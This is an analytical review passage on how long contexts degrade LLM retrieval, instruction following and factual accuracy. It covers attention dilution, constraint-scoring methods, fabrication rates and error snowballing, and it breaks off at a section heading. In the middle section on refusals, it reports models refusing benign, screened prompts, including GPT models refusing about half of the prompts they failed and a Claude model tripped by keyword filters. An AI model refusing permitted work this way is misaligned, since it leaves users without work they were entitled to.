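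Blank space has a similar problem, because it lowered accuracy much more than neutral text of the same length. On general-knowledge questions, the same model scored 59.1 percent without filler, 57.5 percent with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0 percent with as much blank space. These results weaken the two controls that Du and colleagues used to rule out distraction, but do not refute them, since Liu did not test visible neutral text on these questions beyond about 4,000 tokens, and finding a code is much easier than solving a problem.

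Liu claims that competing statements cause the drop in accuracy. When the filler consisted of sentences about other secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. But many of these sentences, about 50 in an average 32,000-token context, gave a different code for the river itself, and nothing marked the right one. Much of the loss therefore comes from the question no longer having a clear answer, which is not degradation in the sense of lower accuracy on an equally hard task. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens without such contradictions, accuracy stayed at 97 percent or higher.

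*UNREAL* (2026) offers a fairer comparison using NoLiMa, with the right passage always present. Passages that a search had selected for their similarity to the question did more harm than the same number of random passages, and the gap widened as the text got longer. Chroma's distractors had the same effect. So competition from similar passages clearly matters, and at least in simple retrieval it may matter more than length.

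### Newer models

Degradation still occurs in 2026. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, two recent models from Chinese companies, alongside Jev, a model that only chooses between given options. All three became less accurate as the context grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, both on NoLiMa with answer options and on BABILong, which scatters the facts for simple reasoning problems through long texts. These contexts are far shorter than the million-token windows that some developers now offer.

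The researchers also located the supporting sentence for each of BABILong's simplest questions and divided the context into five equal parts. All three models were least accurate when the sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy was 80.4 percent.

Neither Duan and colleagues nor Liu ran these tests on the strongest closed models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, and Chroma's results date from July 2025. GPT-4o and Gemini had only small losses in the blank-space test, which suggests that stronger models may degrade less, at least on some tasks.

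### How attention could thin out

One proposed mechanism is the dilution of attention, in which irrelevant tokens take weight from relevant ones. If one relevant token has a score of s and n irrelevant tokens have a score of 0, the relevant token's weight is

e^s / (e^s + n)

With s = 8, e^s is about 2,981, so the weight is about 0.75 when n = 1,000 but only 0.03 when n = 100,000. Keeping a weight of 0.75 at n = 100,000 would require a score of about 12.6. More generally, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that the relevant token's lead must grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

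The formula also shows why competing text can be worse than neutral text. One irrelevant token with a score of 8 takes as much weight as 2,981 tokens with a score of 0. Adding it to the context of 1,000 tokens would cut the relevant token's weight from 0.75 to 0.43. In practice, irrelevant tokens have varied scores, and a longer text is more likely to contain one that scores high by chance.

The same arithmetic applies to a model's own output. *LaPA²* (2025) describes how the share of attention on a fixed opening passage shrinks as the generated text grows. This is one possible reason why models stop following constraints over many turns.

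Real models are more complicated. Some of their attention operations, or heads, may stay focused on the relevant passage while others do not, and training can widen the gaps between scores. Designers can also change the formula. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the context length, which sharpens attention in longer contexts. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces the exponential formula with one that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so adding irrelevant text need not reduce the weight on the relevant tokens.

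Liu measured attention in five small models, using the eight heads in each that focused most on the evidence in a short context. Competing text reduced the share of their attention on the evidence from between 0.51 and 0.77 to between 0.17 and 0.31. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance barely changed until the share fell to about 0.35, then worsened steeply. Across the models, attention on the evidence accounted for 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much the right answer's probability fell, while length accounted for only 2 to 8 percent. But Liu did not test whether changing attention would change performance, and in contexts without contradictory codes, attention accounted for just 2 to 10 percent of the variation.

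Dilution cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy. In the masking experiment, the filler receives no attention and so takes no weight from the evidence, yet accuracy still falls. The remaining factor is the distance between the evidence and the question, and Du and colleagues suspect that models acquire a bias towards certain positions in training.

### Where the evidence sits

According to *FocuSFT* (2026), models attend more to the beginning and end of the context, whether or not the text there is relevant. The first tokens also tend to become "attention sinks", which absorb attention weight when nothing else matches strongly. This leaves less attention for the middle, which fits the pattern Duan and colleagues found.

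Changing how a model represents position can improve its accuracy. With the method in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa rose from 36.7 to 56.5 percent at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2 to 29.1 percent at 32,000. But with or without the method, the model lost about half of its accuracy between those two lengths.

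Position does not matter in every test, either. Chroma found no notable difference between its 11 needle positions. On NoLiMa's harder questions, accuracy fell as the context grew, even when the needle stayed within the last 2,000 tokens. So moving the refund rules to the end of the support assistant's prompt might help it find them, but the other 500 pages could still make it less accurate.

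## How instruction-following failure is defined and measured

Researchers call a single checkable requirement a constraint. If a support assistant is limited to three bullet points, for example, counting them shows whether it kept to the limit. But breaking a constraint is an instruction-following failure only if the model could have followed it, which is harder to establish.

### Inability, ambiguity and refusal

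A tester can check whether a model could have met a constraint it missed by repeating the task with stronger instructions or different sampling settings. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o wrote 326 words when the prompt asked for a 1,000-word analysis. It wrote 988 when the researchers told it to be as long and exhaustive as possible and raised the temperature. Since the model could write about 1,000 words, its short reply was an instruction-following failure. A DeepSeek model went from 130 words to 712, so it is unclear whether it could have written 1,000.

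No model can satisfy some combinations of constraints. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models 444 such prompts. One kind of prompt banned the letter "e" but required the word "telephone". A model has to break one of those rules, so doing so does not count as a failure here.

Ambiguous instructions also make failure harder to measure. "At most three bullet points" doesn't settle whether indented sub-points count, and a tester who counts them may fail a reply that follows a reasonable reading. Benchmark designers try to remove such instructions. For *SEQUOR*, a test of long conversations, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether replies met each constraint, and kept only constraints on which all three agreed at least 70 percent of the time. This filter targets ambiguous requests such as "Write a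 creative response." They also dropped constraints that models usually meet without being asked, such as answering in proper English.

A refusal may be justified if the instruction is harmful or impossible, but tests often count it as a failure anyway. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), by Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, describes asking models for business reports containing thousands of required words. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". GPT-5.5 sometimes replied that it could not fit 4,000 exact terms into a coherent report, which is a fair objection. Refusals in Vasileva's main test were harder to justify, because software had screened the prompts for contradictions. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of the prompts they failed, while Llama and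 Grok models refused less than 1 percent.

### Form and content

The bullet limit is a constraint on form, as are length limits, required words and file formats. "Answer only from the manual" is a constraint on content, which is why the support assistant's invented 30-day deadline was both an instruction-following failure and a hallucination. Unless hallucination is defined very broadly, as Huang and colleagues define it, only violations of content constraints can also be hallucinations, and not all of them are. For example, an assistant that leaves out the warranty after the operator told it to mention it has broken a content constraint without asserting anything false.

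Many tests of instruction following leave out constraints on content. Canaverde and colleagues excluded them because they were harder to extract from real conversations and less likely to apply to other tasks. Vasileva's test excludes factual accuracy because it uses only constraints that a program can check.

A requirement that seems to be about content can become one about form when a program checks it. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) includes an instruction to mention a year, and one reply passed because it contained "2021", though the program could not check whether that was the right year.

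### Checks by program and by judge model

IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, established the use of code to check whether a model has followed instructions. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint that a short program can verify, such as word counts and required keywords. By 2025, even some very small models scored above 80 percent. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models had overfitted to those 25 types. Some developers had generated training data from IFEval's list of constraints.

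Pyatkin and colleagues therefore built IFBench, which adds 58 new types of constraint to requests from real users. One requires two statements for every question. Another forbids using any word twice, which makes it hard to write, for example, a tiramisu recipe. Models that Pyatkin and colleagues had trained on checkable constraints tended to satisfy the constraint at the expense of the user's request. A program that checks only for repeated words would pass a useless recipe as long as it repeated none. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) makes the same criticism of compliance tests in general.

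Checking whether a reply follows instructions about tone, and most instructions about content, takes a judge, usually another language model with a list of criteria called a rubric. For example, InfoBench breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 smaller questions, according to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025). *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a judge which of two replies is better is not a substitute, because the preferred reply may still break the instruction.

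Judge models can accept answers that break an instruction and reject answers that follow it. Canaverde and colleagues had models write answers that deliberately kept or broke a constraint. The judge they chose, GPT-oss-120B, correctly identified 98.8 percent of the violations but only 88.3 percent of the compliant answers. Some of its apparent errors may have been correct judgements, since the researchers checked only a subset of the answers by hand. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o was much too lenient as a judge. On prompts with five instructions, a program found that 57.4 percent of replies followed all of them, while GPT-4o judged that 81.5 percent did. With more instructions, the program's figure was 21.3 percent and GPT-4o's was 65.7 percent.

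Some rubrics also combine hallucination and instruction-following failure in one score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of legal work in which any material hallucination sets a task's score to zero, even if the work meets every other criterion. This makes sense for a law firm, but readers can't tell from the combined score how hallucination and compliance are related.

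### Strict and per-constraint scores

Per-constraint scoring gives the share of all constraints that a model met. Strict scoring gives the share of replies that met every constraint. (IFEval and IFBench use "strict" differently, for checking the raw reply without first removing things like an introductory line.)

Suppose two models each write three replies, with three constraints per reply. One breaks a single constraint in every reply. The other writes two perfect replies and breaks all three constraints in the last. Both have a per-constraint score of 67 percent, but their strict scores, which count only replies that meet every constraint, are 0 and 67 percent. Strict scores depend on how failures cluster as well as how many there are. They suit cases where one violation ruins the reply, such as when a program accepts only a certain format. For a summary that is slightly too long, the per-constraint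 score may be a better guide.

### Scores in 2026

IFEval scores are near the maximum. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, listed the highest-scoring open model, Qwen3.5-27B, at 95 percent. IFBench scores have also risen quickly. In 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent. By November 2026, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3 percent, just ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3.

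Ai2 (2026), which created IFBench, wrote in May that the benchmark had not saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its main index because it no longer distinguished the leading models well enough. Yet in Ai2's figures, the leading models' scores were not all close. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 percent, while three Claude models scored between 54.3 and 58.6 percent, including Opus 4.7, which ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis's index overall.

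A low IFBench score doesn't necessarily mean a model is bad at following instructions in general. In Vasileva's test, which uses 36 other types of constraint, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 49.6 percent under strict scoring and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.4 percent. Rankings also depend on the test's settings. Claude ranked tenth with an output limit of 4,096 tokens, because its reasoning used up the space, and second when Vasileva raised the limit to 16,384.

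### Why many instructions are hard

Strict scores can fall steeply even when every constraint is easy. If a model meets each constraint with probability p, independently of the others, it meets all n with probability pⁿ:

| Chance of meeting each constraint | All 5 | All 10 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

At p = 0.95, the model still meets 19 of 20 constraints on average, but almost two-thirds of its replies break at least one.

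In 2024, Harada and colleagues found that the chance of following every instruction fell roughly exponentially with the number of instructions, a pattern they called the "curse of instructions". Their 2025 study shows that each instruction also becomes harder to follow when others are present, and that the failures then compound almost as if they were independent. They gave models up to ten compatible instructions and tried to predict the strict score. At ten instructions, multiplying the success rates of each instruction given alone produced predictions that were off by 34 percentage points on average. Multiplying the rates measured with the other nine present reduced the error to 2 points. In a programming test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet respected a limit on line length 97 percent of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2 percent of the time alongside five others.

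Vasileva found a similar pattern in newer models. The average chance of meeting a constraint was about 72 percent when it appeared alone, and each added constraint reduced that chance to 92.2 percent of its previous value. GPT-5.5 did best, but its strict score dropped below 50 percent at seven constraints. Twelve of the 15 models dropped below 50 percent at three or fewer. Telling models to plan first didn't help, while a round of self-correction or five attempts instead of one let them handle at most one or two more constraints.

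These limits seem inconsistent with results from tests that use hundreds of instructions. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words, and the best model included 68 percent of them. When Arize repeated the test in May 2026, current models included all 500. GPT-5.5 included 99 percent of the words when given up to 5,000, apart from one dip.

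Two differences account for much of the contrast. The keyword tests score each constraint separately, so a report that includes 99 percent of 5,000 required words scores 99 percent. It would fail under strict scoring because it lacks 50 words. Including a word is also unusually easy, because the constraint stays satisfied once the model has written the word. By contrast, the model can break a limit on sentences or a ban on repeated words at any point until the reply ends. Vasileva found that compliance with constraints on structure, such as the number of paragraphs, deteriorated twice as fast as compliance with constraints on words. Arize's result therefore doesn't show that a support assistant could follow 5,000 rules of different kinds.

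### Where independence fails

The formula is least accurate when several constraints depend on the same feature of the reply. If a prompt asks for six sentences whose first letters spell "refund", a reply with five sentences breaks both rules. Vasileva found that most pairs of constraints failed almost independently, with an average correlation of 0.067 on a scale where 1 means they always fail together. The correlation was 0.50 between the constraints on the number of sentences and the word spelled by their first letters.

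Failures also cluster because some tasks are hard whatever the constraint. In *ComplexIF* (2026), the average share of models that solved a task was 33.5 percent with one constraint, 21.7 percent with two and 13.7 percent with three. If failures were independent, the shares would be about 11 percent with two (0.335²) and 4 percent with three.

Averaging over different models can exaggerate this effect. In Vasileva's data, models met 40.7 percent of the constraints in prompts with eight, and 5.7 percent of replies met all eight, while 0.407⁸ is less than 0.1 percent. If one model met 90 percent of its constraints and another met none, their average would be 45 percent, and 0.45⁸ is about 0.2 percent. But the first model would meet all eight 43 percent of the time, so the average strict score would be over 21 percent, far above the formula's result for the group, even if the formula held for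 each model.

Some instructions conflict, which pushes the strict score below the prediction. Anand and Chattaraj gave GPT-5-mini eight instructions, including one to reply in JSON, a rigid data format. It produced valid JSON but broke four other instructions by doing so, including one that required a heading, which JSON doesn't allow. They classed 15 of 231 pairs of instructions as logically impossible to follow together. They report that about 12 percent of the remaining pairs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts, although their confidence interval runs only from 4.6 to 11.6 percent. As the number of instructions rose to twenty, the share followed fell from about 96 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Part of that decline is not instruction-following failure as defined here, because they did not screen impossible combinations out of their larger prompts.

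The damage also depends on the model. *LIFT* (2026) attaches constraints to particular sections of a document. When the number of constraints per section stayed the same, adding constraints elsewhere in the document had little effect on leading models, but smaller models kept getting worse.

### When instructions conflict

Instructions may come from different sources. Suppose the system prompt limits a support assistant to three bullets, and a customer asks for all ten steps of the refund procedure as a list. If the assistant gives ten bullets, it may have prioritized the customer's request rather than lost track of the limit. That is a failure if the operator's rules rank above the customer's wishes. If nobody has said which comes first, the case is closer to an ambiguous request. The manual can be a third source, but a sentence in it such as "Always list every step" may be advice to the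 company's staff, and the assistant should not take it as an order.

To test whether the assistant forgot the rule or gave priority to the customer's conflicting request, a tester can remove that request and leave everything else unchanged. If the assistant goes back to three bullets, the conflict was probably responsible. Asking it to repeat the rule is a weaker check. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) found that models could reproduce instructions from earlier turns well but still had trouble resolving conflicts between them, so loss of information could not fully explain the failures.

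The order of instructions seems to affect which ones models follow. In *ConInstruct* (2025), models were more likely to follow the later of two conflicting constraints. This could favour a customer's message over the system prompt that precedes it, but the experiment put both constraints in the same prompt, so it did not test whether models prioritise the operator's instructions. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) tested constraints without deliberate conflicts and found that most models followed those at the start of a list more reliably than those at the end, while Claude and Gemini models did the opposite.

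The kind of rule also matters. When Vasileva's impossible prompts required a word containing a banned letter, models included the word 73 percent of the time and never avoided the letter. An operator who finds ten bullets in a reply may therefore gain little by repeating a three-bullet limit. A rule that covers the conflict, such as "use at most three bullets even if the customer asks for more", at least specifies which instruction takes priority.

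## What longer inputs and longer answers do to hallucination

A longer manual and a longer answer both add to a support assistant's context, but the answer adds the assistant's own sentences, including any false ones. Researchers can test the effect of longer documents fairly directly by lengthening the input and comparing the results. Longer answers are harder to study because the model generates their content.

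### Fabrication in longer documents

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) measured fabrication at three document lengths with a method called RIKER. Software fills a database with invented entities and facts, then uses templates to turn the entries into documents. Every right answer is therefore known in advance, and no model can have memorised the documents. The grounding questions can be answered from a single document, while the fabrication questions are about an entity that appears nowhere in the collection or a detail that a particular document omits.

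Roig tested 35 open-weight models with 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 of them also with 128,000 and 11 with 200,000. The tests covered four temperatures, with eight runs per setting, and used 172 billion tokens in total. The table shows some of the results. Each figure is the model's lowest fabrication rate across the four temperatures, in percent, and a dash means the model was not tested at that length.

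| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | – |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55 | 7.22 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27 | 10.42 | 46.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98 | 32.15 | – |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | 43.06 | 34.44 | – |

At 32,000 tokens, the median model invented an answer to about a quarter of the unanswerable questions. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the rate rose for 19 of the 26 models and fell for seven. At 200,000 tokens, it was above 10 percent for every model tested. None of the five models with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens was tested at 200,000, so the best possible rate at that length may be lower.

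GLM 4.6 deteriorated the most. At 200,000 tokens, a length it officially supports, it invented answers to about 70 percent of the unanswerable questions, though it still answered 58 percent of the single-document questions correctly. Its overall accuracy fell from 93 to 38 percent. GLM 4.7 improved at 128,000 tokens but then also became much worse, so a model that does well at one length may not do well at a longer one.

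Some of the improvements may be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 4.0 H Small fabricated less at 128,000 tokens, but each lost about 10 points of overall accuracy, and Roig reports that they also became much worse at grounding. A model that finds less may reply more often that the information is missing, which would lower its fabrication rate without making it more useful.

Roig tested the same models at several lengths, so the results show that larger document collections cause more fabrication in most of them. The right response to an unanswerable question is the same at every length, so the task does not become harder in the way that a longer calculation does. However, a larger collection contains more documents, and probably more entities that resemble the one in the question. Roig's test can't separate the effect of these competing passages from the effect of the additional tokens.

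Roig, the study's only author, works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses. Nobody had replicated the findings with another method when the study appeared. The study covers no closed models, such as Claude or GPT, and its experiments date from the end of 2025, so its rates are not a guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

*Shadows in the Attention* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lengthened the context step by step, but its evidence is weak. The researchers asked questions that invite common misconceptions in 16 rounds, first without any added text and then with one more snippet each time. The snippets were either relevant with a few subtle errors or irrelevant. Across six small models, the reported hallucination rate was already between 78 and 96 percent after the first snippet. By the last round, it was 90 to 92 percent with relevant snippets and 100 percent with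 irrelevant ones.

The high starting rates probably come from the scoring. An answer counted as a hallucination if any of three automatic checks flagged it, and one check flagged any name or number that did not appear in the reference answers, even if it was correct. The figures also look unreliable. Two unrelated models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, have identical results on all ten measures in rounds 7 and 15. From round 7 on, all six models have the same score for similarity to the reference answers. The scores may partly reflect the added snippets, which were the same for every model, rather than the answers.

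### Repetition and temperature

Roig also counted replies that hit the output limit, usually because the model was repeating itself endlessly. Most models almost never hit the limit at 32,000 tokens. Hitting it became more common in longer contexts and depended heavily on temperature. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B hit the limit in 14.05 percent of replies at a temperature of 0, 10.64 percent at 0.4, 6.34 percent at 0.7 and 2.05 percent at 1.

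Roig's explanation is that once repeating a phrase is the most probable continuation, greedy decoding (a temperature of 0) keeps repeating it, while sampling at a higher temperature can break the loop.

Endless repetition and fabrication both became more common with length, but raising the temperature did little to reduce fabrication. At 200,000 tokens, raising GLM 4.6's temperature from 0 to 1 reduced endless repetition from 4.64 to 0.14 percent of replies, but no temperature brought its fabrication rate below 69.53 percent.

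Roig goes further and argues that a temperature of 0 can increase fabrication. In 53 percent of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, the lowest fabrication rate occurred at a higher temperature. This is not evidence that a higher temperature generally reduces fabrication, because three of the four temperatures were above 0, and one of those three would have the lowest rate about 75 percent of the time if temperature made no difference.

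### Grounding and fabrication

Roig concludes that grounding and resistance to fabrication are "distinct, weakly correlated properties". The study reports no correlation coefficient, but its scores for the 35 models at 32,000 tokens give a Pearson correlation of −0.69 between grounding and fabrication, on a scale from −1 to 1. Models that are better at finding facts tend to invent fewer, and the relationship is not weak.

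The two abilities don't always go together, especially in good models. The seven models with grounding scores below 70 percent all fabricated answers to about 40 percent or more of the unanswerable questions. The 15 models with grounding scores above 90 percent had fabrication rates from 2 to 29 percent, and among them the correlation was only −0.14. Their grounding scores all lie between 91 and 98 percent, a range too narrow to account for such large differences in fabrication. For example, MiniMax M2 and Llama 4 Maverick both scored about 97 percent for grounding, but MiniMax M2 fabricated 7 percent of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 29 percent.

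With a correlation of −0.69 across all 35 models, a straight line through the scores also leaves just over half of the variation in fabrication unexplained. For a model with 95 percent grounding, the line predicts a fabrication rate of 21 percent, with a typical error of 13 percentage points. The 35 models are not fully independent observations, since many come from the same few families and one is a compressed copy of another.

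A model can be good at grounding and bad at avoiding fabrication. If it answered every question, and was right whenever the documents contained the answer, it would score 100 percent for both grounding and fabrication. A model that always abstained would score 0 on both. There is therefore no reason to expect, as Roig does, that a model with 90 percent grounding should fabricate about 10 percent of the time. A generally better model may improve on both scores, but to avoid fabrication it must also recognise when the answer is missing and abstain.

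Model families differed more consistently than model sizes, so Roig suggests that developers train this ability separately. Llama 3.1 had fabrication rates of 40 percent with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), 50 percent with 70 billion and 27 percent with 405 billion. GLM 4.5 and its smaller version, GLM 4.5 Air, stayed below 4 percent. Roig's suggestion is plausible, but the study did not examine how the developers trained their models.

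### When a document contradicts what the model has learned

A longer document can also change which source of information a model relies on. Suppose the manual gives a refund deadline of 14 days, but the assistant's training data contained many 30-day deadlines. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, studied this kind of conflict in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, they chose 300 questions that it consistently answered the same way from memory. They then supplied a passage that agreed with or contradicted that answer, and added more and more irrelevant text.

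The models followed the passage less often when it contradicted their memory, and the gap widened with length, to as much as 10 points for Llama. They also gave the memorised answer more often in longer contexts. The added text caused this, since the question and passage stayed the same. An assistant with this problem might give the manual's 14-day deadline when the manual is short and the memorised 30-day deadline when it is long. That would be a faithfulness error, even though the model did not invent the 30 days.

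Fu and colleagues also tested a remedy called STRING. Long distances between tokens are rare in training, so STRING replaces the values that represent them with values for shorter distances. This helped when the text was right and what the model had learned in training was wrong, but it lowered accuracy when the text was misleading and the model had learned the right answer. When all the text was irrelevant, models with STRING more often took a wrong answer from it instead of using what they had learned.

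Better retrieval from the context therefore reduced one kind of hallucination and increased another. This finding comes from one method and two small models, and one of the tests had only 93 questions. The trade-off matters less for an assistant that should answer only from the manual, although taking a deadline from the wrong chapter would still be a problem.

A model can answer a question about a document correctly without using the document, because it may already know the answer. *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore asked models to cite the passages that supported their statements, in contexts of about 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. On questions about a single document, GPT-4o scored 70 percent for recall of the right answer and Qwen2-57B scored 62 percent. Their citation scores were much further apart, at 33 and 4 percent.

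Tang and colleagues attribute such gaps to open models relying more on what they learned in training. Some of the difference could have a simpler cause, since a model that used the right passage but cited it badly would also score low. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are mainly useful as an example of how answers and their support can differ.

### Errors near the end of long answers

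A longer answer usually contains more errors even if the model is equally reliable throughout, just as a reply with more constraints to meet is more likely to break one. An error rate that rises as the answer goes on needs a further explanation.

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* that models hallucinate more towards the end of long summaries. They had four models summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and divided each summary into five equal parts. Software checked each claim against the source and gave each part a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. In Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia articles, the five parts averaged 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61, in order.

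Faithfulness declined similarly in summaries by Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini, and Llama's summaries of scientific papers and government reports also showed the decline. But Mistral 7B's summaries were often least faithful at the beginning. The decline was steeper in longer summaries, while the length of the source made little difference.

The pattern has several possible explanations. Summaries may end with less important or more general material. To check this, Yang and colleagues scored long summaries written by people, which became less faithful in the middle but recovered towards the end. The scoring may also exaggerate the decline because it compares each claim with one source sentence at a time, so a true conclusion that combines several sentences can get a low score. The prompts also required a certain length, such as 1,600 to 2,000 words for an 8,000-token source, so a model that ran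 out of material may have added unsupported claims to reach it.

Yang and colleagues suspect that models attend more to their own text and less to the source as the answer grows. Llama gave the last sentence of its summary nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle one, while Mistral gave all three about the same. This fits the difference in their errors, but comparing two models can't show that attention caused it.

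An experiment with possible remedies provides somewhat better evidence. When software had Llama summarise sections of the source separately and then merge the results, the faithfulness of the summary's last fifth rose from 0.64 to 0.75, and the decline largely disappeared. How the model produces a long summary therefore affects where the errors fall. But this method shortens both the input and the output at each step, so we can't tell which change helped. The experiment also doesn't show whether earlier errors had caused later ones.

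### When one false claim follows another

Error accumulation, or "snowballing", happens when an error already in the context makes later errors more likely. For example, if the support assistant invents a 30-day deadline, it may then invent a rule about when the 30 days begin. Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that snowballing becomes a bigger part of the problem as models grow.

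In the main experiments, models of different sizes answered open-ended questions from memory, and a Claude model with web search checked each claim. The table shows how often a claim was unsupported, depending on whether the claim before it was supported. It covers only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

| Qwen3 model | After a supported claim | After an unsupported claim | Ratio |
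|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

These figures show that unsupported claims cluster, but not that one causes the next. An answer about a scientist may be accurate on her famous discovery and then move to her childhood, which the model knows little about. Several false claims would then appear in a row even if none of them influenced the others. Restricting the comparison to answers with both supported and unsupported claims excludes topics the model knows nothing about, but it doesn't exclude difficult passages within an answer.

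The ratio's maximum also depends on the model. The smallest model was wrong 74 percent of the time after a supported claim, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.35 (100/74). But the difference between the two rates also grew with model size, from 6 to 21 points, so this limit does not fully explain the increase in the ratio.

Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is true only in the sense that they deteriorate more over the course of an answer. On one set of questions, the smallest Qwen3 model's rate of unsupported claims began at 63 percent and rose by 14 percent of its starting value. The rate for the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, began at 11 percent and rose by 153 percent. These increases imply final rates of roughly 72 and 28 percent, so the larger model was still much more accurate at the end.

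To explain the deterioration, Chakrabarti compares the model, M, with a larger one, O, which serves as a reference. For each possible next token x, the disagreement between them is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

The average of δ over the tokens that M might draw is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when they are identical. The average squared disagreement has two parts:

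E[δ²] = KL(p_M ‖ p_O)² + Var[δ]

The first part is the squared bias. The second is the variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk. Suppose M is completing a sentence about the refund deadline and gives "14" a probability of 0.8 and "30" a probability of 0.2, while O gives them 0.95 and 0.05. With natural logarithms, δ is −0.17 for "14" and 1.39 for "30". Its average is 0.14, so the squared bias is 0.02, while the risk is 0.39. M is close to O on average, and almost all of the squared disagreement comes from the chance of drawing "30".

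If M does draw "30", the number becomes part of the context for everything that follows. Chakrabarti found that M's own uncertainty rose sharply at the first unsupported claim but lost half of that increase within a single token, while Risk took about three to five tokens to lose half of its increase. A model can therefore seem confident again soon after an error, even though its predictions still differ from the larger model's. Risk's share of the squared disagreement also grew with model size, from 31 percent at 1.7 billion parameters to 49 percent at 14 billion.

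The average square of any varying quantity equals its squared average plus its variance, so the equation is not evidence for this account. The larger model is also an imperfect reference for truth. Evidence for the account has to come from changing the risk and observing what happens.

### What the intervention shows

Chakrabarti ran the larger model alongside the smaller one while the smaller one generated text. Whenever the larger model favoured a token to which the smaller one gave a much lower probability, software adjusted the smaller model's probabilities for about two tokens. This made tokens with an unusually high or low δ less likely but left the average of δ, and therefore the bias, unchanged.

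Compared with the same answers without the adjustment, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 percent in six models from three families. For the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, it fell from 34.6 to 12.8 percent. The answers were about as long as before and contained nearly as many claims, so the models did not simply say less. In four of the six models, increasing the risk instead brought little or no improvement, which suggests that the benefit didn't come from just any interference. (The other two did not provide a clean comparison.)

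This is evidence of causation, because only the adjustment changed. But the size of the effect is uncertain. The answers were only about 256 tokens long, and four of the models had no more than 23 answers each. Chakrabarti also picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. The method is not a practical remedy in this form, since an operator who can run the larger model could use it to write the answer instead.

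The experiment also doesn't show that one false claim causes another. The larger model's probabilities determine which tokens to suppress, so suppression may have blocked each false claim separately. The number of false claims would then fall even if none led to another.

A second experiment comes closer to testing that influence. Chakrabarti took answers with two unsupported claims in a row and made the adjustment only between them, leaving the first claim in place. This prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second claims. But Chakrabarti had selected only answers whose second claim was unsupported without the adjustment, so almost any change in the tokens could have produced some improvement.

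For example, the adjustment prevented 33 to 39 percent of second claims by the model with 8 billion parameters. But in the table above, only half of that model's claims after an unsupported one were also unsupported, so drawing the continuation again without the adjustment might have worked just as well. The selected answers may have been harder than average, but without comparing the two methods, it is impossible to tell how much the adjustment contributed.

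A more direct test would replace the first false claim with a true one, leave everything before it unchanged, and let the model continue. If the model then made fewer false claims, the original one must have contributed to those that followed it. Chakrabarti reports no such experiment.

### Reasoning from a planted falsehood

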